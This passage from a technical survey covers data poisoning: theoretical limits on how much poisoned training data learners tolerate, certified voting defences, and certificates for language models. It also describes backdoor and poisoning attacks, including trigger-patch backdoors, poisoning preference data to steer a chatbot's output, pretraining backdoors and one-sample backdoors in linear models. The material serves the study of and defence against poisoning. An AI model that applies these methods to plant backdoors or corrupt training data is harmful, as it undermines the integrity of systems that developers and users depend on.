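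The same paper also shows that if an attacker corrupts at most a share δ/4 of the data, a test can still tell the two distributions apart with on the order of 1/δ² samples. Attackers who choose their changes after seeing the whole dataset are hardly more powerful than those who don't. Theorem 2 shows that corrupting a share δ of the data defeats every test. So for two known distributions and a large training set, the lethal dose is δN to within a small constant factor, whatever n is. In terms of n, it can lie anywhere between the order of N/n and the order of N/√n.

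N/n still serves as a safe dose. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that poison at a rate below about H²/9 raises the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor, and H² is roughly 1/n. For problems of this type, N/n is therefore a lower bound on what a good learner can tolerate, whereas in the conjecture it is an upper bound.

In one of the paper's examples, a learner must tell two distributions apart using both decisive and weak evidence. Under the first distribution, symbols 1 and 2 each appear half the time. Under the second, for one choice of numbers, they appear 49% and 50.8% of the time, and the remaining 0.2% is a third symbol that the first distribution never produces. On clean data, the learner can wait for the third symbol, which takes around a thousand samples. An attacker who changes 0.1% of the data can make that symbol equally common in both cases. The learner must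 then rely on the slight imbalance between symbols 1 and 2, which takes tens of thousands of samples.

With a training set of 5,000, five poisoned samples (0.1%) therefore do serious damage, much as the conjecture predicts. With ten million samples, poisoning 0.1% is harmless, and the attacker needs to poison about 0.5%. The conjecture's rule is off by a factor of about five at most, because decisive evidence, though rare, accounts for much of the difference between the two distributions.

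### What would save the conjecture

The direct repair is to assume the missing half. Let δ be the distance from the true task to the nearest plausible task in which $x_0$ has a different label. If some learner succeeds with at most a constant times 1/δ clean samples, then δN is at most a constant times N/n, and Theorem 2 gives the ceiling.

This condition is much easier to meet when labels are noiseless. Suppose two tasks have the same distribution of inputs and each gives every input one fixed label. The tasks can then differ only on inputs that they label differently, and any sample of such an input rules out one of them. H² therefore equals 2δ, the most favourable value possible. A learner may still need many more than 1/δ samples if it has to rule out many rival tasks at the same time. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke et al., 2022) studies this problem for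 whole classes of possible rules.

Moderate noise makes the N/n rule only slightly less accurate. If 80% of readers call a certain newsletter legitimate, a majority vote of five readers is right more than 90% of the time, so n is 5 and 1/n is 20%. The majority vote over a large training set stays correct until the attacker flips nearly 30% of the labels. The rule is much less accurate when every sample gives only a little information about $x_0$. A photograph might be such a case if thousands of loosely similar training photographs each provide slight evidence for the right class. The rule would then understate how much poison a good learner could withstand. An input whose label depends on a few near-identical training examples is much closer to instance memorization.

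As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the general conjecture. Suya and colleagues discuss it and describe it as rigorously proven for bijection uncovering and instance memorization. They leave out the Gaussian case without explaining why. They also suggest that two properties of a dataset, how far apart its classes are and how widely each class is spread, may help to explain n for simple linear classifiers. Wang and Feizi still called the rule a conjecture in 2023. Vallinayagam and colleagues come closest to refining it, but their theorems cover only the choice between two known distributions, and a learner facing real photographs or emails must rule out far more possibilities.

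## What learning theory proves about targeted poisoning

To handle large numbers of rival possibilities, learning theorists fix a *hypothesis class* in advance, the set of rules that might be the right one. For a spam filter, the class might contain every rule that adds up a weight for each of nine chosen words and labels the email spam if the total passes a threshold. The theorems concern how well a learner can do on the worst distribution of inputs, mostly in tasks with two labels. For targeted attacks they give a limit of about 1/n, as in the conjecture. But n here is the amount of clean data needed for a whole class of rules on its worst distribution, whereas the conjecture's n is the amount needed for one input.

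### Measuring a class of rules

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Rules of the form "spam if it has at least t exclamation marks" have d = 1. They can label any single email either way, but they can't label an email with two exclamation marks as spam and an email with five as legitimate. The rules with nine word weights and a threshold have d = 10.

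In the *realizable* setting, some rule in the class is right about every input. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, so theorists measure a learner by its *excess error*, its error minus that of the best rule in the class. Real spam filtering is agnostic, partly because people disagree about whether newsletters are spam.

With clean data in the realizable setting, the best known general guarantee is an average error of at most d/(n + 1) after n examples, whatever the distribution. For d = 10, this bound is 5% after 199 examples. No learner can do much better on every distribution, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε clean examples.

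The attacker in these theorems sees the whole training set, the target and the target's label, and then replaces up to a share η of the training examples. The learner doesn't know which input is the target. The *targeted error* is the share of randomly drawn targets that the learner gets wrong under such an attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway.

### Poison that grows more slowly than the data

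Gao and colleagues used partition voting to prove that any class learnable from clean data stays learnable if the poisoned share shrinks to zero as the training set grows. With N training examples, of which the attacker may replace b, their learner makes about √(bN) parts of √(N/b) examples each. (The exact version adds some constants and a way of assigning examples to parts that the attacker can't disturb by reordering them.)

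If N is a million and b is 100, there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker can reach at most 1% of the voters. If N grows to 100 million and b only to 1,000, there are about 316,000 parts of about 316 examples each, and the attacker can reach at most about 0.3% of the voters. As N grows this way, the voters become more accurate and the attacker reaches a smaller share of them, so the targeted error goes to zero.

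The outcome is very different when the attacker can poison a fixed share of the training data. Gao and colleagues describe a task in which the inputs lie on two parallel circles in three-dimensional space, one circle for each label, and the possible rules are planes through the point midway between the circles. The attacker picks a short arc around the target and flips every training label on it, then does the same on the mirror-image arc of the other circle. The poisoned data is indistinguishable from clean data for which the correct rule is a steeply tilted plane that cuts through both circles. A learner that becomes more accurate with more clean data will eventually learn the tilted plane and mislabel the target.

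The attacker can make the arc as short as they like, so any fixed share of poison is enough, however small. They can also put the arc anywhere, so almost every target is vulnerable. As a result, a learner that can reach perfect accuracy on clean data has a targeted error close to 100% once the training set is large enough.

In experiments on real datasets, Gao and colleagues also found that models with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler ones. They suggest that flexible models are easier to mislead about a target because they fit the data around it more closely. Two standard ways of discouraging close fitting didn't help.

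### A fixed share of poison

A learner can escape the two-circle attack by accepting some error. Hanneke et al. showed that in the realizable setting, if the attacker replaces a share η of the training set, the lowest achievable targeted error on the worst distribution is Θ(dη).

Their learner also uses partition voting, splitting the N training examples into about 7ηN parts of 1/(7η) examples each. Suppose the spam filter with d = 10 has a million training emails and the attacker may replace 100 of them, so η is 0.01%. The learner then trains 700 voters on about 1,430 emails each.

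1. Each voter has an average error of at most 10/1,430, or 0.7%.
2. It follows that on at most 4.2% of emails are a sixth or more of the voters wrong. (If it happened more often, the average error would be above 0.7%.)
3. The attacker can change at most 100 of the 700 voters, which is one in seven.
4. On the other 95.8% of emails, fewer than a third of the voters are wrong even after the attack, so the majority is right.

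The general bound is 42dη. The size of the parts depends only on η, so a larger training set adds voters without making any of them more accurate. The two-circle attack therefore doesn't defeat this learner. If the poisoned arc covers a small enough share of the data, most voters' training data contains no poison.

The proof that no learner can do much better uses a setup similar to the instance memorization task. It takes d inputs that the class shatters, makes one of them very common, and gives each of the others a probability of η/2. For d = 10 and η = 1%, nine rare inputs each have a probability of 0.5%. In a training set of 10,000, each rare input appears about 50 times, and the attacker may replace 100 examples.

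If the target is one of the rare inputs, which happens 4.5% of the time, the attacker can usually rewrite every copy of it in the training data. Because the class shatters the inputs, the labels of the other inputs give no information about the target's label. The learner can either use the copies, which may all be forged, or ignore them and guess. Hanneke et al. show that the learner's targeted error is at least η(d − 1)/16, or about 0.6% here. More training data doesn't help, because the attacker's budget grows with it.

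These bounds lead to the 1/n rule. To keep the targeted error at ε, the poisoned share can be at most of order ε/d. Reaching an ordinary error of ε takes n clean examples, where n is of order d/ε, so the tolerable poisoned share is of order 1/n. For d = 10 and ε = 5%, n is about 200 and 1/n is 0.5%, or 250 examples in a training set of 50,000.

That figure is rough because the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ widely. The 42dη bound guarantees a targeted error below 5% only up to a poisoned share of 0.012%, or about six examples in 50,000. The lower bound's formula reaches 5% only at a share of about 9%, or 4,400 examples. Hanneke et al. didn't try to tighten the constants and list closing the gap as an open problem.

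This result is the closest thing to a general proof of the conjecture. It covers every hypothesis class with more than two rules, and shows that learners can tolerate a poisoned share of order 1/n and that on some distribution they can't tolerate more. The conjecture goes further by claiming the same limit for every distribution and every input.

### Noisy labels

Hanneke et al. left the agnostic setting partly open, and Chornomaz and colleagues largely settled it in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. The best achievable excess error is √(dη), up to constant and logarithmic factors. Reaching an excess error of ε on clean data takes about n = d/ε² examples. Setting √(dη) equal to ε gives a tolerable poisoned share of η = ε²/d, which is again of order 1/n. For d = 10 and ε = 5%, n is of order 4,000 and the tolerable share is of order 0.025%.

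The constants are even looser here. The theorem guarantees an excess error of at most 5% only if no more than about one example in two billion is poisoned, and the lower bound never forces an excess error above 2.8%. The theorem shows how the limit scales but can't be used to calculate an actual dose.

This result is compatible with the noisy coin, which tolerates a poisoned share of order 1/√n, because the two problems define errors differently. The conjecture treats the more likely label as correct, while the agnostic theorem requires the learner to match the label that the target actually received, which the attacker sees before choosing the poison.

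A fair coin shows why this matters. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses and must predict the next. With clean data, any learner will be right half the time. Now suppose the learner predicts by majority vote and the attacker may alter 100 tosses. The numbers of heads and tails usually differ by about 100, and altering 100 tosses can shift that difference by 200. The attacker can therefore usually make the majority tails when the next toss is heads, and vice versa, so the learner is wrong almost every time.

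Every deterministic learner has this weakness at some bias of the coin, so a good learner has to randomize. It could pick 100 of the 10,000 tosses at random and take their majority. On average only one of the 100 is altered, which seldom changes the majority, so the learner's error rises only from 50% to about 58%. Chornomaz and colleagues also built a learner that keeps its guarantee even if the attacker knows its random choices in advance.

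No learner can avoid this problem. A learner has to predict tails for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time and heads for one that lands heads 60% of the time. At some bias in between, changing the share of heads in the data by one or two percentage points must noticeably change its prediction, and the attacker can choose a coin with that bias.

The conjecture doesn't apply to a fair coin, because neither label is more likely. It concerns a coin with a given bias, whereas in the agnostic theorem the attacker can choose the coin to suit the budget and the learner. So the theorem's 1/n rule doesn't contradict the noisy coin's higher tolerance, and it can't be used to defend the conjecture's upper limit.

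### Attacks on all inputs at once

Indiscriminate attacks follow a different rule. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, full version 1993), Kearns and Li studied *malicious noise*, in which each training example has a fixed probability of being replaced with anything an adversary chooses. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution and the state of the learner, but has no particular target. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data.

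Their proof uses two rules that the adversary makes impossible to tell apart. Suppose newsletters make up 5% of email, and the rules differ only in whether newsletters are spam. If newsletters are legitimate, the adversary adds newsletters labelled as spam until they match the number of correctly labelled ones, which takes 4.8% of the training set. If newsletters are spam, the adversary adds equally many labelled as legitimate. The learner sees the same data either way, so in one case it gets every newsletter wrong.

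This limit doesn't depend on d, and learners can get fairly close to it. Kearns and Li showed that for a finite class, choosing a rule that disagrees with few of the training examples works at noise rates up to ε/4, or 1.25% for an error of 5%, though finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computing time. The number of examples needed does depend on d. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, it is at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ when the noise rate is Δ below the limit.

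The nine rare inputs show where the extra factor of d comes from in targeted attacks. An indiscriminate attacker who can replace 1% of the data can rewrite every copy of two rare inputs, which adds about 1% to the error. A targeted attacker only has to rewrite the copies of the target, so all nine rare inputs are vulnerable. Together they make up 4.5% of targets.

The table compares the three limits for an error (or excess error) of 5%, leaving out constants and logarithms.

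| Attack and setting | Tolerable share | With d = 10 | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, realizable | ε/d | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Targeted, agnostic | ε²/d | 0.025% | 0.00025% |
| Indiscriminate, realizable | ε | 5% | 5% |

Kearns and Li also proved an early result similar to the N/n rule. They showed how to convert any efficient learner that needs s clean examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (ln s)/s. The new learner trains on many separate batches of s examples, some of which will probably be clean, and keeps the rule that disagrees least with a further sample. This gives a lower bound on the noise learners can tolerate, whereas the conjecture's 1/n is an upper bound. The method works only against indiscriminate attacks, since a rule that is wrong about a single target could easily pass the final check.

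All these limits assume an intelligent adversary. If labels flip at random, many efficient learners can be modified to reach any desired accuracy at any noise rate below 50%, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts.

### An attack that needs about √N samples

One theorem seems to imply a much smaller lethal dose. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that an attacker can make a deterministic learner fail on a chosen input almost every time by replacing about √N of its N training examples, up to logarithmic factors, with correctly labeled ones. For N = 1,000,000, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, or 0.1%, and the share falls as the training set grows.

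The attack takes an error that a learner would occasionally make by chance and makes it almost certain. Suppose a learner trains on 10,000 emails, half of which mention money on average, and it mislabels the target whenever fewer than 4,900 emails mention money. This happens by chance in about 2% of training sets. A typical training set has around 5,000 such emails, so the attacker has to replace about 100 of them with correctly labelled emails that don't mention money. Replacing 200 is enough for about 98% of training sets. The general theorem uses the same property of random samples. If a certain kind of training set comes up by chance reasonably often, almost every other training set is only about √N replacements away from one.

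The attack requires that the learner already fails on this input with non-negligible probability, meaning at least one over some fixed power of N. Wang and colleagues mention the attack and note this condition, which also reconciles the attack with the guarantees for partition voting. For example, suppose the training set is a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A majority vote goes wrong by chance only if the number of heads is 20 standard deviations below average, which essentially never happens. The attack therefore has essentially no existing chance of failure to amplify, and the attacker needs about 10,000 changes instead of 1,000.

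So the √N attack matters most for inputs that the learner sometimes gets wrong even without poisoning. If a learner mislabels a certain photograph in one of every 20 training runs, each on a fresh clean set of 50,000 examples, replacing a few hundred examples may be enough to make it fail nearly every time, unless the factors hidden in the bound are large.

The attacker also has to see the entire training set before choosing what to replace. In earlier attacks by some of the same researchers, the attacker had to decide on each example without seeing later ones, and tampering with a share p of the data raised the error only by an amount of order p. The 2018 theorem shows only that the replacements exist. Later work, including *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), developed attacks of this type that run in reasonable computing time.

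### From the worst distribution to a real task

The lower bound of Hanneke et al. relies on a very artificial distribution, with one common input and a few rare ones that are unrelated to each other. A real task with the same hypothesis class may tolerate far more poison. Gao and colleagues give the example of inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the correct rule is a flat boundary through the centre. The VC dimension is d, so the worst-case theorem allows a poisoned share of order 1/d. But on the sphere, a learner that chooses the boundary with the fewest training errors tolerates a share of order 1/√d for 99% of targets, given enough data.

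This is also a counterexample to the conjecture's ceiling, and it involves no label noise. A learner with no prior idea of the boundary's direction needs on the order of d clean examples. With only d/2, it has no information about how the boundary tilts in half of the dimensions. So if d grows a hundredfold, n also grows about a hundredfold, but the tolerable share falls only tenfold.

The boundary closest to the true one that would change a typical target's label differs from it on a fraction of inputs of order 1/√d, and the attacker has to forge about that much evidence. A learner starting from nothing needs far more than √d examples to rule out wrong boundaries in all d dimensions. The ceiling can therefore fail in a noiseless task when the learner must rule out many rival rules.

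For neural networks, the worst-case bounds are usually vacuous. A large network can fit almost any labelling of its training set, even a random one, so its VC dimension is at least about N. Replacing a single example makes η equal to 1/N, so dη is already about 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet Levine and Feizi's partition voting uses neural networks as voters and still gives a proven guarantee for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Real photographs are much easier to learn from than the worst distribution a network could face, and VC dimension doesn't measure that difference.

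## Defences that prove how much poison they survive

Most certificates that put a lower bound on the lethal dose come from partition voting, which Levine and Feizi introduced as Deep Partition Aggregation. It was the first method to give such guarantees for neural networks against an attacker who can insert and remove any samples, and most later certificates discussed here build on it.

### How partition voting works

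1. A *hash function*, a fixed rule that turns a training sample into a number, assigns each sample to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, with the samples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed.
3. Each of the k models votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label with the lower number.

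The hash must depend on the sample alone. If the developer assigned samples to the parts in rotation, inserting one at the start would move all the others to a different part and could change every model. With a hash, inserting or removing a sample affects only its own part, and therefore at most one vote. The fixed order and seed ensure that the other models come out exactly as before.

Suppose there are 250 models, of which 180 vote "cat", 40 vote "dog" and 30 vote for something else. The most a poisoned sample can do is turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which cuts the lead of 140 by two. The answer therefore survives any 70 insertions and removals, or 69 if "dog" wins ties. With $v_1$ votes for the winner and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the certified attack size is about

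$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}$$

Even a unanimous vote can't survive more than k/2 changes.

The certificate assumes that a single bad sample gives the attacker full control of a model, so it holds however the poison is designed. It also works when the developer's data may already be poisoned. If a suspect training set produces a vote of 180 to 40, the clean version would have produced the same answer, as long as the two sets differ by no more than 70 samples.

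The certificate shows only that the answer would stay the same, even if it is wrong. Researchers therefore report the *certified fraction*, the share of test inputs that the vote gets right and would provably still get right under an attack of a given size.

### Why the guarantee is of order N/n

If each part holds n samples, there are k = N/n parts. Suppose a model trained on n samples gives the right label for some input with probability p and the most popular wrong label with probability q. The winner then gets about pk votes and the runner-up about qk, so the certified attack size is about

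$$\frac{p - q}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{n}$$

With a pass mark of 90%, p − q is at least 0.8, so the guarantee is at least about 0.4 N/n. For a CIFAR-10 photograph whose n is 1,000, that is 20 insertions or removals.

This argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Wang and colleagues need the conjecture's ceiling only for their further claim that partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant. Both the ceiling and the optimality claim fail for the noisy coin.

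In Levine and Feizi's results, weak votes didn't add up nearly as well for a typical image as they do for the coin. On a coin-like task, cutting the parts to a fifth of their size would more than double the certificate, because many weak votes add up. On CIFAR-10, going from parts of 1,000 photographs to parts of 200 reduced the median certificate from nine to five. On MNIST, going from 50 digits per part to 20 raised it only from 448 to 509, while a single voter's accuracy fell from 77% to 50%. This may be due as much to training neural networks on very few images as to the images themselves.

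### Stronger defences from better learners

If the guarantee is of order N/n, halving the data a learner needs should double the guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their baseline used Levine and Feizi's small convolutional network and training recipe. For the improved learner, they kept the network but added AutoAugment, a ready-made set of stronger image distortions, and trained it for 600 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, instead of 200.

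Single models trained this way matched the baseline's accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues then increased the number of parts until the improved voters were only as accurate as the baseline ones. At a similar certified fraction, the vote survived attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on GTSRB.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that the baseline with 50 parts certifies 46% of CIFAR-10 test photographs against an attack size of 10. A doubling means that a similar share would be certified against an attack size of about 20, or 0.04% of the training set.

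The experiment supports the practical advice to look for data-efficient learners, but it is weak evidence for the conjecture. Twice as many voters of the same accuracy will usually have twice the lead, so the result is close to arithmetic. The experiment also can't show that no other defence would do better. The guarantee has a small gap, because one of the two sets of distortions used on CIFAR-10 had been tuned on CIFAR-10 itself, and the proof doesn't cover poison that was already there during the tuning. The other set had been tuned on ImageNet and worked about as well.

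Levine and Feizi had already found a larger effect of the same sort in an easier case, where the attacker can change only labels and every voter can therefore first learn from all the photographs without their labels. With 1,000 parts of 50 labels each, the vote was right on 89% of CIFAR-10 test photographs and survived 392 wrong labels for at least half of them. On the very easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version classified 95.5% of test digits correctly, and all of those answers survived 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007, or 46% of the training set. This fits the expectation that easy tasks can tolerate a lot of poison.

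Wang and colleagues also reasoned that if partition voting is optimal, any defence that clearly beats it must contain a more data-efficient learner. Their candidate was a defence based on *nearest neighbours*, which labels a photograph by a vote among the most similar training photographs. When low accuracy on clean data was acceptable, this defence survived much more poison than partition voting did on CIFAR-10.

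The nearest-neighbour defence judged similarity by a hand-designed summary of the edges in each picture, which gave it information that an untrained neural network lacks. Wang and colleagues built a learner from the same summary. It takes a vote among the training photographs within a fixed distance of the test photograph, and abstains if there are none. Partition voting became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence when it used this learner to cast the votes.

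This was a more serious test than the one with distortions, because failing to find such a learner would have cast doubt on the claim of optimality. But it is one case on one dataset, and the rival defence was fairly easy to convert because it was already a vote among training samples.

### Getting more out of the votes

Later methods keep the vote and try to prove that it survives more poison. *Finite Aggregation*, by Wang and colleagues, lets the parts overlap. With 50 parts and a spreading factor of 32, the method cuts the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into 1,600 pieces of about 31. It then trains 1,600 models on 32 pieces each, so each model still gets about 1,000 photographs. A poisoned photograph reaches 32 of the 1,600 models, or 2% of the vote, the same share as one model in 50.

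The gain comes from counting votes more carefully. The original certificate has to treat every poisoned sample as flipping a correct vote. But if 20 of the 32 models that share a piece vote "cat" and 12 already vote "dog", making all 32 vote "dog" cuts the lead of "cat" by 40 votes instead of 64. The developer can calculate this reduction for every piece and then assume that the attacker picks the pieces that do the most damage. On CIFAR-10 this gave 38% of test photographs a larger certificate, but the average increase among them was only 1.2 samples. Certified fractions rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, but this required training up to 32 times as many models.

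The same paper estimates how much the guarantee loses by treating each input separately. With 50 ordinary parts and an attack size of one, 67.9% of CIFAR-10 test photographs are individually safe. Accuracy provably stays at or above 68.8%, because no single change can spoil all the other photographs at once. The gap is only 0.9 percentage points at this attack size, and calculating it for larger attacks takes too much computing.

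*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes that the original method wastes. In the example with cats and dogs, 30 of the 250 models vote for neither. Each of them still gives every label a score, so the method holds a second round between the top two labels in which all 250 models vote. If 20 of the 30 score "cat" above "dog", the result is 200 to 50, and overturning it takes about 75 changes instead of 70.

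The attacker also has new options, such as helping two rivals overtake "cat" in the first round or getting a third label into the run-off. The certificate is the smallest number of poisoned samples that any of the attacker's options requires.

The table shows certified fractions on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, where no certificate can exceed 25. "Averaged voters" means that Rezaei and colleagues trained each voter 16 or 32 times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

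| Method | Models trained | Attack size 5 | Attack size 10 | Attack size 15 | Attack size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| With run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Averaged voters (16 seeds) with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
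| Averaged voters (32 seeds), no run-off | 1,600 | 65.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Averaged voters (32 seeds) with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The run-off adds a few points and needs no extra training. With 250 parts, training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with a spreading factor of 16.

Rezaei and colleagues also claim a gain of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation. Almost all of it comes from averaging 32 seeds, as the last two rows show. The jump between 16 and 32 seeds is strange, because doubling the number of seeds made almost no difference in the other settings where they tried it. The 47% figure therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

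These methods raise the constant in front of N/n but don't change how the guarantee grows with the size of the training set. The maximum for partition voting is still k/2, with or without a run-off.

### Limiting the attacker's time instead

Assuming a limit on the number of poisoned samples is unrealistic if the attacker can post a million fake items as easily as a thousand. Wang and Feizi therefore drop this limit and assume only that the attacker can't backdate anything. Their *Temporal Aggregation* trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. If 24 models vote and the attack began eight months ago, the attacker controls at most the eight newest ones, however much poison they contain, and can't change the result if the other 16 agree.

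The test used 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017, and the task was to name the section each one appeared in. For a sizeable share of headlines, the answer provably survived any attack that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The method lost little accuracy, partly because news changes so fast that a single model did best when trained on only the latest month, and even then was right just 54% of the time. A developer who already retrains every month would need to do almost no extra training.

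Surviving unlimited poison here doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the conjecture's attacker can tamper with any part of the training set, including the oldest data. An attacker who keeps posting for more than a year can also corrupt most of the 24 models.

### The price in accuracy and computing

Splitting the training set into smaller parts gives each model less data to learn from, which makes the vote less accurate. Levine and Feizi's vote is right on 70% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs with 50 parts and 56% with 250, whereas an undefended model can reach about 95%. The problem gets worse on harder tasks. On the reduced-resolution ImageNet pictures, a single model was right 53% of the time, but Wang and Feizi's vote was right only 35.9% of the time with 3 models and 18.3% with 16. A vote of 16 models can certify robustness to at most eight insertions or removals, or 0.0006% of the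 training set, so the defence loses about two thirds of the single model's accuracy in return for very little guaranteed protection.

They recommend choosing the number of parts by training one model on a small fraction of the data and checking that it is nearly as accurate as the developer needs the whole system to be. In theory, many inaccurate models can produce an accurate result by voting. In these experiments, the vote of 16 models was more accurate than its individual voters but far less accurate than the single model.

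Computing time was less of a problem. A voter trained on a sixteenth of the data doesn't need to be as big as a model trained on all of it. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so Wang and Feizi made each of the 16 voters a quarter as wide. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model, but classifying 50,000 pictures took 78 seconds instead of 14.

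In practice the vote can also stop attacks larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by pasting a black square on some training pictures and giving them the wrong label. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded on 70% of test pictures with the square against the single model and on 23% against the vote of 16. With 128, it succeeded on 95% against the single model and 84% against the vote, and with 384 the vote gave almost no protection.

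In the first of these attacks, each voter received about two poisoned pictures out of 80,000, the same poison rate as in the full dataset. Two pictures were often too few to teach a model the trigger, so for this attack the number of poisoned samples mattered as well as the rate.

### Certificates for language models

Each token a language model generates influences the ones after it, so a certificate for the fifth token doesn't hold if the attacker can change the second. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) present what they describe as the first certificates for generated text. In the basic version, the models vote on each token and continue from the winner. The certificate for a passage is then the smallest certificate among its tokens.

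They also argue that most changes to a text are harmless, so it is often more useful to prove that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Producing a particular output takes more poison than just changing the original one. In the vote of 180 for "cat" to 40 for "dog", an attacker can force a tie by switching 70 votes from "cat" to "dog". To make a label with no votes win, the attacker must switch 91 votes from "cat", leaving it with 89.

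In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained a small, one-billion-parameter language model to choose the right software tool for a user's request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. For the median request, making the system call a different valid tool would take at least 249 insertions or removals of training examples (about 0.5% of the data), close to the maximum of 250. The copies' vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

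This is a much better result than on ImageNet, probably because all 500 copies start from a model that already encodes a lot about language and tools. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data and assumes that the starting model is clean. The result also doesn't test the conjecture's upper limit, since a model that already encodes what the tools are for may not count as a plausible learner. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and the accuracy to 54%.

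The guarantees were much weaker for free-form answers. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers into 20 parts and used it to train three models of one to four billion parameters. Against an attack of size one, plain voting certified the first token for 86% to 95% of prompts, and on average about the first six tokens of an answer. Against an attack of size nine, it certified the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts. A run-off raised that to between 42% and 62%.

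Voting again did better against a real attack than the proofs guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up Tesla, the attack worked 49% of the time on one of the single models and 6% of the time on the vote of 20. Every voter had poison in its data, so no certificate applied. Voting probably still helped because each voter produced the attacker's text less than half the time and the others outvoted it.

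Backdoors remain a problem because the certificate for a prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with a trigger added, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check the triggered prompt in advance. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open challenges. No certificate of this type yet covers pretraining, where certification would take far more compute. Guaranteed protection against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would require more than 500 separately pretrained models.

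## How little poison undefended training needs

Most developers train a single model on all their data, with no certificate. Such a model can fail at doses far below N/n, and how far below depends mostly on what the attacker wants. One poisoned sample can plant a backdoor in a simple model, while poisoning 3% of the training set may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Why clean data do not dilute a backdoor

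A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "vehicle", a negative total means "animal", and one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean photograph. That pixel adds zero to the total whatever its weight, so clean photographs provide no evidence about what the weight should be.

An attacker now adds one image, labelled "vehicle", that has the value r in the corner pixel and 0 everywhere else. A standard training method chooses the weights w that minimise

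$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i\, w\cdot x_i)$$

The first term penalises large weights. The second adds a loss for each sample $x_i$ that doesn't fall clearly on the correct side, where $y_i$ is +1 for vehicles and −1 for animals. The constant C sets the balance between the two. For the weight v on the corner pixel, only the penalty and the poisoned sample matter, so training minimises

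$$\frac{1}{2}v^2 + C\max(0,\ 1 - rv)$$

The solution is v = Cr if r is below 1/√C, and v = 1/r if it is above. The number of clean photographs doesn't appear in either formula, so v is the same with ten thousand as with ten million. To use the backdoor, the attacker brightens the corner pixel of an animal photograph until v times the pixel's value outweighs everything else. Predictions on clean photographs don't change.

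This is the simplest case of a result by Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They checked it on real datasets by adding a feature that was zero in every clean sample. On 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions agreed to two decimal places.

The result does depend on whether training sums or averages the losses of all samples. The formula sums them. If a developer averages them and keeps the penalty fixed, C is in effect proportional to 1/N, and the strength 1/√C grows as √N. With a hundred times more clean data, the attacker then needs a sample ten times stronger, even though the clean data contain no evidence about the corner pixel.

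A learner that ignored the corner pixel would classify the triggered photographs as well as the originals, so the task itself is no harder. Yet a single poisoned sample is enough to make the undefended classifier fail, however large N/n is.

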